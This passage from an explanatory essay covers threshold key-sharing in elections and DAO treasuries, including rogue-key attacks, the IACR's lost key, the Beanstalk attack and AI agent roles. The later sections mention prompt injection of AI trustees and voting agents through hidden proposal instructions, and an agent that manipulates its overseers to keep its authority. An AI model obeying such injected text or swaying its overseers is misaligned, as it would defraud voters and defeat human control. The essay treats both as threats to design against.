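The accountant can cheat by waiting until the others have published 8 and 9. The accountant secretly picks 4 as the key for the whole election, which makes the public key 2⁴ = 16, and then works out what to publish:

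16 / (8 × 9) = 13 (modulo 23).

The three published numbers now multiply to 16. The treasurer and the chair think decryption needs all three of them, but the accountant can read every ballot alone. Cryptographers call this a rogue-key attack.

To fix this, each trustee must prove that they know the secret behind the number they publish. The usual method is a Schnorr proof, which works like the Schnorr signatures described earlier and doesn't reveal the secret. The accountant published 13 without knowing its exponent, so they can't produce this proof. The exponent is 4 − 3 − 5, or 7 modulo 11, and calculating it would require the other trustees' secrets.

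In a threshold system the trustees also split their own secrets into shares. Each trustee publishes a disguised version of every number that defines their line or curve, and the others check their shares against the published values. Most election systems follow a design published by Torben Pedersen, which relied on these checks to prevent cheating, but the checks work only if enough of the checkers are honest.

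Benaloh and colleagues show how the attack works under a 3-of-3 rule, where each trustee uses a parabola and publishes three numbers. Suppose the chair is helping the accountant, so only the treasurer's check matters. The accountant publishes 13 as the first number, as before, and sends the treasurer the share 6. The treasurer's software checks that the accountant's three numbers multiply to 2⁶, which leaves a remainder of 18. The accountant picks 4 as the second number and calculates that the third must be 3, because 13 × 4 × 3 = 156, which also leaves 18. The check passes, although the accountant still doesn't know the secret behind 13.

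The attack works whenever fewer than k trustees are honest, because the honest trustees' shares then don't determine the cheater's curve. It therefore takes n−k+1 dishonest trustees, the same number that could cause a deadlock. Under 2-of-3 and 3-of-5, the attack gives no advantage, since n−k+1 equals k. Under 3-of-3, one dishonest trustee is enough. Under 4-of-5, it takes two instead of four, and with the earlier value of p = 0.05 the chance of capture rises from 0.003% to 2.26%. A group that raised its threshold for safety could end up much less safe, and the record of the key ceremony would look normal.

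One repair is for trustees to publish a hash of all their numbers before anyone reveals them, so that nobody can choose their numbers after seeing the others'. ElectionGuard requires a Schnorr proof for the published numbers. Belenios, an open-source voting system, instead makes each trustee prove that they know their final share of the key.

The Belenios specification cited an earlier security proof that did not account for the attack. Benaloh and colleagues found that Belenios itself was not vulnerable and provided a new proof. It shows that k−1 corrupt trustees could break the encryption only if ordinary single-key encryption of the same type were also breakable. The proof assumes that trustees can exchange shares privately and that they all see the same public record.

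Someone could also bypass the trustees by swapping their key for another before voting starts, so each trustee has to confirm that the election uses the key they made. The designers of Verificatum, another voting system, suggest that trustees meet in person and compare hashes. In Belenios, trustees exchange their keys through the voting server and check that their own keys appear in the election record. ElectionGuard trustees compare a hash of the published record with one computed from what they saw.

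### How real elections hold their keys

Benaloh and colleagues also reviewed how elections were using these methods as of 2024.

| System | What decryption requires | What limits the trustees' independence |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, older version | One key in a hardware security module, which a set number of officials unlock | One device holds the whole key |
| Switzerland | Keys held by Swiss Post and by the cantons | All of Swiss Post's teams have the same employer |
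| Belenios | Every trustee, or k of n | Trustees exchange their keys through the voting server |
| ElectionGuard in Franklin County, Idaho, 2022 | k of n trustees | The election administrator stored the devices and the backup keys |

As is usual when an executor holds a complete key, anyone who extracted Estonia's key could ignore the officials' approvals. Switzerland did more to prevent common-cause failure. Swiss Post kept its four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so one flaw in Windows or Debian would not expose them all. The cantons' keys could also make the people holding keys more independent of each other, but it is unclear whether the cantons used Swiss Post's software.

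The Idaho election formally had a threshold, but its trustees had very little independence. They were ordinary citizens using devices they were given, with software already installed. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint, but the administrator kept the devices in a safe, along with thumb drives containing copies of the keys. Anyone who could open the safe could take the drives and bypass the fingerprint check. The stakes were low, since voters cast only 113 ballots and the county kept no link between paper ballots and names. Internet voting is riskier because the server can link each ballot to its sender.

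The backup copies had a sensible purpose, which was to keep the count from failing if a volunteer lost a key. Voters will probably blame the organisers for a failed count, so organisers have a strong reason to keep copies of every key. An AI agent managing the election and told to make sure the count succeeds might make the same copies, so its instructions and permissions should rule that out.

### The IACR's lost key

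The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) experienced the consequences of having no backup in 2025. Its members include many of the world's leading cryptographers. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a survey of electronic voting, notes that they have elected their board every year since 2010 with Helios, a browser-based voting system.

According to Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, members voted from 17 October to 16 November to fill seven posts. Under the association's bylaws, the three members of its election committee served as trustees, and decryption needed all three keys. Two trustees uploaded their parts of the decryption. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, which the committee called an honest mistake. Nobody could read the result, although the encrypted ballots were intact.

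The IACR (2025) cancelled the election on 21 November and began a new one the same day, with the same candidates and voters and with voting open until 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him. The committee also promised written instructions for trustees and a 2-of-3 rule. Helios had no built-in threshold decryption, according to the podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), so the association needed either modified software or something like the copies passed around the table. No AI agent was involved in the failure.

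The new rule reduced secrecy. The committee had chosen three keys so that no two trustees could collude, but under 2-of-3 any two can read individual votes. The tradeoff depends on how often trustees lose keys. If each of the 16 elections since 2010 had three trustees, one lost key in 48 would be about 2%. At that rate, moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 reduces the chance of an unreadable result from 5.9% to 0.12%. If each trustee has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the move also raises the chance that enough trustees are corrupt to read the votes from 0.0125% to 0.73%.

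For a professional association the trade-off was probably worthwhile, though the two failures are hard to compare. A lost key is obvious and requires a second vote. Colluding trustees could read ballots without anyone knowing, and the lost secrecy could not be restored. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that a quorum can sell a decryption key that does not reveal which members made it. Bribed trustees therefore face little risk unless there is a way to trace them, and the paper proposes one.

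The association could have kept its original protection with more trustees. A commenter on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) suggested a 3-of-5 rule, which still prevents any two trustees from reading votes and survives two lost keys. The association would have to find two more trustees and perhaps change its bylaws.

### Trustees who press the buttons they are told to

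The calculations for the IACR assume that trustees decide independently, which Benaloh and colleagues doubt. In practice, trustees tend to use the same software from a single supplier and rarely understand what they are being asked to decrypt. If the authority asked for extra decryptions, probably no one would notice.

In the cooperative's vote, the administrator could ask the trustees to decrypt (4, 16) instead of (6, 12), and the same steps would reveal that the first voter chose yes. A less obvious method would be to request the total with and without that ballot, then subtract to find the person's vote. If the three trustees decrypt whatever they are shown, voters have hardly more privacy than if one administrator held the whole key.

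This is a strong objection to how elections use trustees, but a weaker one to the threshold itself. Even careless trustees protect the key from an outsider who breaks into one office, but they don't protect voters from the authority that supplies the trustees' laptops and tells them when to press the button.

Replacing the citizens with AI trustees would not solve this by itself. If the authority chose the model, wrote its instructions and ran it on its own servers, the authority could still control every key. Three copies of one model could also all fail for the same reason. And an attacker could mislead a model that reads requests in ordinary language, either with a forged court order or through prompt injection. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* warns election offices about prompt injection.

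A short, ordinary program can perform a trustee's most important check exactly, without a language model. Before decrypting, the trustee should use it to multiply the published ballots together, confirm that the result matches the request, and refuse any later request for a slightly different total. A forged letter cannot cause the program to make an exception.

AI could be more useful as an assistant to the trustees. Benaloh and colleagues would like trustees to bring their own software and devices, but find that hardly any have the expertise. A coding model could now help a trustee write or review the short program they need before the election. The trustees should use different models and suppliers, test their programs in a practice election, and keep their keys on devices the assistant cannot access. Otherwise the assistant's supplier could take the position the authority holds today.

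Another solution, from Benaloh and colleagues, is to replace human trustees with secure hardware. Several devices would hold shares of the key and decrypt whatever the administrator submitted, but each would keep a signed log of every decryption and finally prove that it had erased its share. Once the administrator published the logs, anyone could check whether the devices had decrypted anything besides the totals.

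This would let the public check what human trustees can only promise. It would reveal a breach of secrecy but not prevent one. It also depends on the manufacturers, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from cheaper devices of this kind. Using devices from several manufacturers, with a threshold, reduces that risk.

### What a quorum cannot prove

When the IACR cancelled its election, it wrote that the three-key design stopped two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes. The keys help keep individual votes secret, but the outcome needs a different protection because a quorum can agree on a wrong number. For example, three of five trustees could validly sign a statement that the cooperative's vote had three yes votes when it had two.

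Outsiders can catch this from the published records. Anyone can multiply the three encrypted ballots and confirm that the result is (6, 12). Each trustee also publishes a proof that they used the secret behind their public number, so a trustee who entered a false value in place of 9, 2 or 4 would fail the check. Each ballot needs a proof that it contains 0 or 1, because a dishonest voter could otherwise encrypt 100 yes votes, or minus five. Observers can run all these checks without trusting the trustees, and can repeat them years later.

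Other errors can happen before the ballots reach that record. A hacked phone could encrypt "no" when the voter chose "yes". Some systems let voters test the software by having it open an encrypted ballot, which they then discard and replace with a new one. This catches cheating only if enough people do it. The software also has to implement the proofs correctly. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability*, Helios'16 is the only variant of Helios proved to provide both secrecy and verifiability, and even that variant fails a separate requirement about eligibility, which matters because an accurate count still gives a wrong result if the ballots come from the wrong people.

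Matt Bernhard, who works on voting systems, says in the podcast episode that few people have the skill and time to run such checks. US elections rely on paper ballots instead. Officials can compare a random sample of the ballots with the machine's record of each one. If a machine had misread 1% of the ballots, checking 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A close election needs a larger sample, because a smaller error rate could change the winner.

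Certification should require both a quorum of officials and evidence from an audit. The officials' signatures show that the people with legal authority accepted the result, and the audit gives them a reason to accept it. An AI agent could check that every precinct's total appears in the final sum and list any differences. It shouldn't count as one of the k officials who must approve the result, and a clean report from it doesn't replace examining the paper ballots.

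### An agent that proposes voter-roll changes

Suppose a county with 100,000 voters wants an AI agent to search its voter roll for people who have died, moved away or registered twice. Under the Election Assistance Commission's current advice, the county would not do this, since the work involves voters' personal records and legal decisions. If a county did go ahead, it should run the agent on a system the county controls and give the agent a read-only copy of the roll.

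The county appoints five officials, two from each of the two largest parties and one who belongs to neither.

| Action | Who has to approve it | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a removal | Nobody, up to a daily limit | The agent attaches the original records |
| Removing a voter | Three of the five, including one from each party | The voter gets notice and can appeal |
| Restoring a voter | Any one official | The panel reviews restorations every month |
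| Changing the agent's matching rules or limit | Four of the five | The panel tests the change on a sample first |
| Stopping the agent | Any one official | Restarting it takes three |

The party requirement stops one party's two officials from removing its opponents' supporters with only the independent member's help. It also lets either party block every removal by refusing to cooperate. If each official is independently unavailable 10% of the time, the chance of deadlock rises from 0.86% under an ordinary 3-of-5 rule to 2.3%. Deadlock is tolerable because a blocked removal leaves the voter on the roll. An extra name does no harm unless somebody votes under it, and poll workers have other chances to catch that.

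The daily limit should match the time the officials have. If a careful review takes five minutes and each of the five officials can spend two hours a day on reviews, they can complete 120 a day. Each removal needs three reviews, so the agent should propose no more than 40 removals a day. If the agent flagged 17% of the county's voters, as the software did in West Bengal, the reviews would take about 425 working days at that rate. In that case, the officials should reject the matching rule rather than try to review faster.

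Testing the rule on a sample would reveal the problem earlier. As with planted errors, if 59 randomly chosen flags all proved correct, reviewers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agent's flags were wrong. But even 5% of 17,000 flags is 850 eligible voters, so each flag would still need individual review. Field checks matter too, but India's Election Commission restarted its software for finding duplicate voters after dropping the ground verification its own manual required, according to The Reporters' Collective's *ECI pulls a U-turn, rolls out algorithms midway into SIR*.

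Each approval should cover one named voter, the reason for removal, and a hash of the evidence and the current record. A single signature on a list of 5,000 names would recreate the problem in West Bengal. At least one official should look up the original record without using the agent's summary. For a suspected death, the official should check that the date of birth and address on the death certificate match the voter's, since two people can share a name.

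After three officials approve, the executor sends the voter a letter with the exact reason for the proposed removal and instructions for objecting in person, by post or online, then waits for a reply. If the voter objects, someone outside the panel decides the case, and the county has to prove its claim. Letters can get lost, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that a voter has moved, and the county should try a second method of contact before it removes anyone.

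Voters also need a way to discover a mistake if the letter never arrives. India's Supreme Court ordered the Election Commission to publish the names of about 12.5 million flagged people (Roy, 2026, *Supreme Court Orders Election Commission To Publish 1.25 Crore Names Having Discrepancies*). A public list lets neighbours and parties spot errors, but it also exposes people to harassment. A private lookup page and published totals for each area and reason would give the county much of the benefit while better protecting voters' privacy.

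Removals have to stop early enough for notices, appeals and printing to finish before the election. If voters have 30 days to answer a notice, an appeal can take another 30, and printing the polling-station lists takes 14, the county must send its last notice at least 74 days before the election. The US National Voter Registration Act requires systematic removal programmes to finish 90 days before a federal election, so a US county would have to complete the whole process by then. The executor should enforce the cut-off date and refuse later removals from this programme even if all five officials sign. Restorations can continue through election day.

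In the county, a voter with an open appeal would stay on the roll and cast a provisional ballot. Officials would keep it in a sealed envelope until the appeal is decided, and count it if the voter wins. In West Bengal, by contrast, the Supreme Court would not let people vote while their appeals against exclusion were pending, according to Scroll's *EC deviated from SIR process by introducing ‘logical discrepancy’ category, observes SC*.

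## Applying the rule in DAOs

Unlike an election office, most DAOs have no list of voters who each get one vote. They count tokens, which anyone can buy, and a program pays out money when holders of enough tokens vote yes. A k-of-n rule can protect a DAO's treasury, but it has to be added to a voting system that counts tokens rather than people.

### From a token vote to a payment

Suppose a DAO with 10 million tokens worth $5 each and a $20 million treasury wants to pay an auditing firm $400,000. It follows the rules of the lending platform Compound, as Messias and colleagues (2023) describe them in *Understanding Blockchain Governance*.

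At Compound, someone who controls at least 25,000 votes submits the payment as code. Token holders discuss it for two days. Software then records how many votes each account has, and voting runs for about three days. The payment passes if most votes are in favour and the yes votes represent at least 400,000 tokens, or 4% of the total. This second condition is the minimum turnout, although only yes votes count towards it. The treasury's program can send the money after an execution delay of at least two days.

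| Stage | Length | What a multisig or elected council could do |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 2 days | Check that the code does what the description promises |
| Voting | 3 days | Warn voters, or cancel the proposal if the rules allow it |
| Execution delay | 2 days | Cancel the payment |
| Payment | Immediate | Refuse to co-sign, or pause the treasury |

The execution delay is the best time to intervene because the result is known and the money hasn't moved, but someone needs the power to cancel. At Compound, a proposer can withdraw a proposal at any time before execution, and anyone can cancel it if the proposer's votes fall below 25,000. Neither power helps if the proposer is a thief who keeps enough tokens to meet that threshold.

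Many DAOs vote on Snapshot, a service that records votes outside the blockchain. A Snapshot vote cannot move money by itself, so DAOs often rely on a multisig to carry out the result. The multisig's members can ignore the vote or pay someone the voters never approved.

### Why a token threshold is not a k-of-n rule

Compound requires at least 400,000 votes to pass a proposal, but one person can own all of them. Messias and colleagues examined 99 executed Compound proposals and found that the median number of voters needed to reach this minimum and pass the proposal was two.

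An attacker can also buy votes. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) notes that large investors can buy enough tokens on the open market to sway decisions. They need far less than half of the tokens if most holders don't vote. If holders of 6% of the example DAO's tokens vote no and the rest don't vote, a buyer can outvote them with just over 600,000 tokens. These would cost about $3 million, before the purchases pushed up the price, and would give the buyer control of $20 million.

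Borrowing the tokens is even cheaper, because the borrower needs to hold them only when the software records the votes. At an interest rate of 20% a year, borrowing $3 million of tokens for a day would cost about $1,600, though the borrower would have to put up collateral.

A higher minimum turnout gives limited protection because the attacker's own tokens count towards it. It also makes deadlock more likely. If the example DAO required 10% turnout instead of 4%, its usual voters could no longer pass any proposals.

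Some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens, which stops people from borrowing votes for a day. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* finds that lock-ups and obstacles to trading can reduce the risk from large investors. They also discourage small holders who might need to sell.

Another idea is quadratic voting, in which an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens. One account with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes. But if its owner splits the tokens evenly among 100 accounts, each account gets 10 votes and the owner gets 1,000. With one token in each of 10,000 accounts, the owner gets 10,000 votes, one per token. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examines how such attacks defeat voting rules meant to limit the power of the rich.

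### The Beanstalk attack

On 17 April 2022, an attacker briefly acquired most of the votes at Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay worth a dollar, and used them to steal from it. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million. The attack did not involve an AI agent.

The attacker used flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. Lenders require no collateral because the whole transaction fails if the borrower doesn't repay. Beanstalk gave people who deposited assets votes that counted immediately. Its emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal at least one day after it was submitted.

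The attacker submitted two proposals the day before the theft. One would donate $250,000 to Ukraine, and the other would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. The next day, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the transfer, took the assets and repaid the loans.

Beanstalk had a one-day waiting period, but it came before the decisive votes, so the proposal appeared to have almost no support during that time. Compound's rules would have stopped the flash loan attack, because the software records voting power before voting starts and a flash loan has to be repaid within the same transaction. They would not have stopped an attacker who bought the tokens or borrowed them for longer.

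A rule that several known people must approve the transfer would have been harder to defeat, since the attacker could not have borrowed their signatures. When Beanstalk restarted in August 2022, it put a community multisig in charge of upgrades.

### How few voters decide

Most token holders don't vote. *Concave is the New Linear* gives a typical turnout of about 5% of circulating tokens, and Xia and colleagues cite another study that found an average of 6.3%, with the top tenth of voters holding 76.2% of the voting power. Turnout looks higher when researchers count only tokens that can vote. Compound's holders must assign their votes to themselves or to a delegate before they can use them, and Messias and colleagues found an average turnout of 33% of assigned tokens, which was roughly 12% of the tokens in circulation in November 2022.

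The updated version of their study covers more than 370 proposals at Compound and the trading platform Uniswap, up to August 2024. Three to five voters were enough to decide most of them. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that controlling more than half of the delegated votes takes 16 delegates at Uniswap, 13 at Compound and one at ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses.

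Newer data suggest that some safeguards make concentration worse. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 large DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, using blockchain data from September 2025. In 32 of the 36 DAOs that require holders to register before voting, holders had registered fewer than half of the eligible tokens. At Compound, registered tokens made up 19% of the total, so a buyer who acquired and registered slightly more than that could outvote everyone already registered.

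Registration has a good purpose, which is to prevent voting with a DAO's own treasury tokens or with tokens that employees have not yet earned. But Pahari and colleagues found that one DAO had allowed treasury tokens to be registered and five had allowed unearned tokens to be. Nineteen of the 48 DAOs had no limit on how many new tokens they could create. In such a DAO, creating tokens should count as a rule change, because whoever controls token creation can create a majority.

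Delegation was meant to let busy holders give their votes to someone who follows the issues. But on the Cardano blockchain, 94% of people who delegated their votes never changed their delegate, even when the delegate became inactive, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). In March 2026, the ten largest delegates held 48.7% of the active voting power. If one of them handed the job to an AI agent or had their key stolen, most of the votes delegated to them would probably stay with that delegate.

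It is also hard to find out who these voters are. Born, Gati and colleagues searched by hand for the leading voters in four DAOs in 2022 and 2023 and could not identify about a third of them (*Who to regulate?*, European Central Bank working paper). Without knowing who its main voters are, a DAO can't check whether they are independent of one another.

Large holders have a reason to protect a DAO, since a theft would reduce the value of their tokens, but their interests can differ from everyone else's. The study that Xia and colleagues cite found that people who managed proposals earned returns 9.5% above the market around the time they created the proposals, which suggests insider trading. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research showing that in 7.54% of 872 DAOs, or about 66, the project's own contributors had enough votes on average to decide the outcome on their own.

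### Jobs for AI agents

Low turnout is the main reason people want AI agents to take part. The jobs they propose carry very different amounts of power.

| Role | What the agent does | Harm if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Summarises proposals and recommends a vote | Misleads everyone who relies on it |
| Checker | Compares a proposal's code with its description | Lets a disguised theft through |
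| Delegate | Votes for many holders | Casts all their votes for the attacker |
| Personal voter | Votes for one holder | Casts one holder's votes, or many if the agents share a flaw |
| Treasury operator | Pays bills and manages investments | Spends whatever it can reach |

*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes research systems that do several of these jobs, including drafting proposals and submitting them to the blockchain. Checking is the most attractive job to start with, because an agent can be very useful by warning voters about suspicious code, without any authority to spend or vote. The absence of a warning must not count as an approval, because attackers would then look for code that the agent misses.

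At the other extreme, *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a DAO that people would hand over to AI in stages. In the last stage, software creates an agent for each group with a stake in a proposal and combines the agents' judgments into a final decision, without human oversight. If the agents all run on the same model, they could make the same mistakes even though they represent different groups.

### Buterin's case for personal voting agents

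In a February 2026 post, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that DAOs suffer mainly from a shortage of attention. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* summarises the post. Buterin rejects the idea that "AI becomes the government", which he expects to work badly while AI is weak and to be extremely dangerous once it is strong. He proposes instead that each person have their own agent, which would learn from their past actions and vote for them. They would then no longer have to choose between reading every proposal and giving their votes to a large delegate.

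Personal agents could make a DAO much harder to buy. If they raised turnout in the example DAO from 6% to 50%, a buyer would need 5 million tokens to outvote everyone else. Those tokens would cost at least $25 million, which is more than the treasury holds.

But this protection depends on the agents judging proposals independently. Suppose agents that run on one model cast 60% of the votes. An attacker who finds wording that fools this model can pass a proposal by buying only the tokens needed to submit it. Using models from different companies would help, though they also share many errors.

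In September 2025, ForkLog quoted Buterin as warning that if an AI allocates funding, people will hide instructions such as "gimme all the money" wherever they can. He was criticising a single AI in charge of the money. Personal agents spread the decision across many users, but they all read the same proposal, which an attacker may have written. The agents could read the code and a summary from a fixed template before the author's argument. This would leave less room for hidden instructions, but it would not help with an honest-looking proposal that was a bad idea.

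Personal agents may also have little voting history to learn from. In the data up to 2022, 51% of Compound voters had voted on only one proposal. An agent could also use its owner's messages and purchases, but then it would hold a detailed private profile, and its public votes could reveal parts of that profile. An agent should ask its owner when it is unsure, although an owner who wanted to avoid reading proposals may accept whatever it suggests.

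*Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post from a rival project called BeTrueCore, accepts Buterin's diagnosis but argues that people should vote for themselves, using cryptography to keep their votes private. This would protect voters from social pressure and still let them listen to one another and change their minds, but it would not give them more time to read proposals.

Privacy also has limits as a defence against bribery. Choi, Liu and Zikas, in *Blockchain Governance via Sharp Anonymous Multisignatures*, designed a signature that reveals how many people approved a proposal but not which ones. Voters can still choose to prove how they voted, so a briber can demand proof before paying. The method also relies on an honest moderator to collect the votes.

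### An AI that voted on past proposals

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of an AI voter so far. The researchers gave an agent running on GPT-4o mini 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap and the lending platform Aave. For each proposal, the agent could look at the forum discussion, earlier proposals, market data and the votes already cast. It chose the option it predicted would most help the organisation in the long term, but its choices had no effect on the DAOs.

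The agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, while human voters who had taken part in at least five votes agreed with the result 76.6% of the time on average. When the researchers withheld the discussion and the running totals, the agent still chose the winner 91.7% of the time, so it was not simply copying the leading side.

Most of these votes were easy to predict, however. On average, the winning option received 94% of the voting power. A delegate's choice matters most on contested proposals, where the winner received 60% or less. The agent matched the result on only 54.2% of the 156 contested proposals, and on 58.1% of those with two main options, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

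Matching the result is also a poor measure of judgment, because it lowers the human score when a person votes against a popular but harmful proposal and raises the agent's score when the agent approves it. Capponi and colleagues therefore looked at how token prices moved after the decisions. Depending on the type of proposal, prices rose after 32–52% of the decisions the agent supported and 46–48% of those the DAOs adopted, so there is little sign that the agent chose better.

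Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini and would probably understand the proposals better. The experiment's larger limitation is that nobody tried to fool the agent. Xia and colleagues reviewed five AI governance systems, including this one, and found that no production DAO with real stakes had deployed any of them. They also found no study that measured how well AI and human decisions agree when the system is under attack. A DAO could run such a test itself by giving candidate agents old proposals, some of them altered to hide a theft.

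### Capping the agents' share of the vote

Xia and colleagues suggest a limit on the combined voting power of all AI agents. If W is the total voting power and W(AI) is the part that agents control, then

W(AI) ≤ τ × W,

where τ is a share that the DAO chooses. They know of no DAO that enforces such a limit.

The choice of W matters a lot when turnout is low. Suppose τ is 20% and agents control 10% of all tokens, well under the cap. If every agent votes but only 5% of the human-held tokens do, the agents cast 10% of all tokens and the humans 4.5%, which gives the agents 69% of the votes cast. To keep them to 20%, the DAO would have to apply the cap to votes cast and count each agent-held token as about 0.11 of a vote.

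Even then, the cap works only on agents that identify themselves as agents. A blockchain account doesn't show whether a person or a program controls it. If half of the agents in this example posed as people, the software would count those agents' votes in full, and the true share of all agents would be 62%, despite the 20% cap. Only the agents that identified themselves would lose influence, and they would lose most of it.

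A DAO could instead give full votes only to accounts whose owners prove they are human. That would exclude companies that hold tokens legitimately and people who want to stay anonymous. It also wouldn't stop a verified person from copying an AI's recommendation every time. For now, a cap may be useful for agents that a DAO has formally appointed as delegates, but the treasury needs protection that works even if the DAO has miscounted its agents.

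### Elected councils

Several DAOs already have a second safeguard, a security council of named people who can act faster than a token vote allows. The best-known councils are at Optimism and at Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum.

Arbitrum's token holders elect a council of 12, and nine members must approve an emergency action. Arbitrum's constitution allows no more than three members from one organisation. Blocking an emergency action takes four members, so no organisation can do it alone.

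Optimism uses a nested rule. As of 2025, an upgrade needed approval from 10 of the 13 members of its security council and from five of the seven signers at the Optimism Foundation. An attacker would have to capture 15 people across the two bodies, but the absence of three foundation signers or four council members could block an upgrade. If each person is unavailable 10% of the time, the chance of deadlock is 5.9%, compared with 2.6% for Arbitrum's single council.

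L2BEAT, a group that rates the security of such networks, sets standards for these councils. To reach the middle of L2BEAT's three stages, a network needs a council with at least eight members and an approval threshold of at least 75%. Enough members to block a decision (at least three in a 6-of-8 council) must come from outside the organisation that runs the network, and the public must know who they are. At the highest stage, the council may act only on bugs that the software itself can prove, and users must have at least 30 days to leave before other upgrades take effect.

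Thieves robbed KelpDAO, a service for people who deposit ether, and held about 30,766 ether of the proceeds on Arbitrum. In April 2026, Arbitrum's council moved this ether to an address the thieves could not control, where it would stay until Arbitrum's governance decided what to do with it. An ordinary token vote would have given the thieves days to move it first.

Critics say security councils bring back the central control that DAOs were meant to remove. The KelpDAO case supports this criticism, because nine people took assets from an account without its owner's key. The owner was a thief, but a court or government might later press the council to take a dissident's money. Electing the council only partly addresses this problem, since the few large holders who dominate other votes can also choose its members.

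Defenders reply that thousands of engaged voters rarely control a DAO, even without a council. If three to five holders can decide most votes, a council of 12 named people may spread power more widely. Serious software bugs also need a response sooner than a week-long vote allows. In August 2024, after audits found flaws in Optimism's new system for checking withdrawals, its operators used an emergency fallback to restrict who could take part in the checks. Users had to repeat some steps to withdraw their money, but nobody had exploited the flaws.

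The criticism is strongest against councils that can immediately take money or replace software. A council that can only cancel or pause has much less power to abuse, although it can still block decisions it dislikes. Letting token holders overrule the council would solve that problem, but it would also let anyone who bought a majority of tokens overrule it. A slow override is a reasonable compromise because it gives honest holders time to organise or leave.

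### A complete design for a treasury agent

Suppose the example DAO wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. It sets up a committee of seven, and the agent is not a member.

| Action | Who has to approve it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Paying approved suppliers, up to $10,000 a day in total | Nobody | None |
| Adding a supplier | Four of the seven | 48 hours |
| Other payments, up to $1 million in any 30 days in total | Four of the seven | 48 hours |
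| Payments above that limit | Five of the seven and a token vote | 7 days |
| Changing the limits, the software or the rules | Five of the seven and a token vote | 7 days |
| Stopping the agent or cancelling a payment | Any one member | None |
| Restarting the agent | Four of the seven | None |

The agent spends from an account that never holds more than $50,000, and unused allowance does not carry over. The committee tops up the account, and each top-up counts towards the committee's own $1 million limit. The rest of the treasury is in an account that the agent cannot access, and no add-on program can move money from it without the approvals in the table.

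Two of the seven seats go to delegates, two to the DAO's staff, and one each to an outside accountant, a security specialist and a representative of the DAO's users. No organisation may hold more than two seats. With the earlier values of p and q, requiring five of seven approvals gives a 0.0006% chance of capture and a 2.6% chance of deadlock. Requiring four gives a 0.019% chance of capture and a 0.27% chance of deadlock.

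**Information.** Members see a summary that software builds from the payment itself. A second AI model, which has no vote and comes from a different company than the agent's model, compares the code with the description and flags any mismatch for the members.

**Delay and stopping.** Members take turns checking the queue every 12 hours, including at weekends, and need up to 24 hours to investigate and cancel a payment. The delay before a payment therefore has to exceed 36 hours, and 48 hours leaves some margin. Repeated cancellations require more signatures, up to four, as in Optimism's system. Stopping the agent also cancels its pending payments and revokes any permissions it has given to other programs.

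**Expiry.** An approval lapses after three days if the payment has not collected enough signatures to enter the queue. The agent's own authority ends after 90 days unless the committee renews it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a similar system, in which an agent needs more support to start than to continue and loses its computing power if support falls too low. Here, appointing the agent takes five members and a token vote, and renewing it takes four members.

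An agent might manipulate the people who decide whether it continues, a problem Chandra and colleagues leave unsolved. A treasury agent could do this by favouring suppliers who have friends on the committee. The agent therefore doesn't pay the members' fees, and members can't own or work for a supplier it pays.

**Replacement.** Token holders elect members for one-year terms. Three seats are up for election first, two more after four months and the last two after eight months. Token holders also elect two substitutes. Any member can suspend a suspect key without changing the thresholds, and five members can bring in a substitute after three days. The committee can't cancel an election, so it can't keep itself in office.

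### Testing the design

**A hijacked agent.** An attacker takes over the agent just after a member has checked the queue. The next check comes within 12 hours, and the member stops the agent immediately. If midnight falls before that check, the attacker can spend two days' allowance, or $20,000. The attacker has to route the money through an approved supplier, which may reduce the loss. If everyone misses the theft, the most the attacker can take is the $50,000 in the account, as long as nobody tops it up.

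The hijacked agent can send the committee false requests as well. It has no vote, so it still needs to deceive four people.

Taking control of Drift required only two signatures, but this committee requires four of seven, so an attacker who deceives two members still needs two more. If the other five members each have an independent 5% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least two of them sign is 2.3%. If all seven rely on the same misleading screen and each of the five has a 50% chance of being fooled, that chance rises to 81%. One member therefore checks requests on separate software. Even if four members sign, the other three have 48 hours to cancel, and the committee cannot lose more than $1 million in 30 days.

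If one of the seven members disappears, four of the remaining six can still make payments, but the chance of deadlock on payments rises from 0.27% to 1.6%. Rule changes are affected more because they need five of the six, which makes their chance of deadlock 11.4%. Appointing a substitute restores the original figures. If three members disappeared at once, the other four could still pay bills but could not appoint substitutes, so the DAO would have to wait up to four months for the next election.

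Suppose a buyer spends about $3 million on tokens to get a majority, then wins a vote to transfer the whole treasury. The transfer also needs approval from five committee members, who refuse. The buyer can now vote down every large payment and rule change, but the committee can still spend up to $1 million a month, so the staff get paid.

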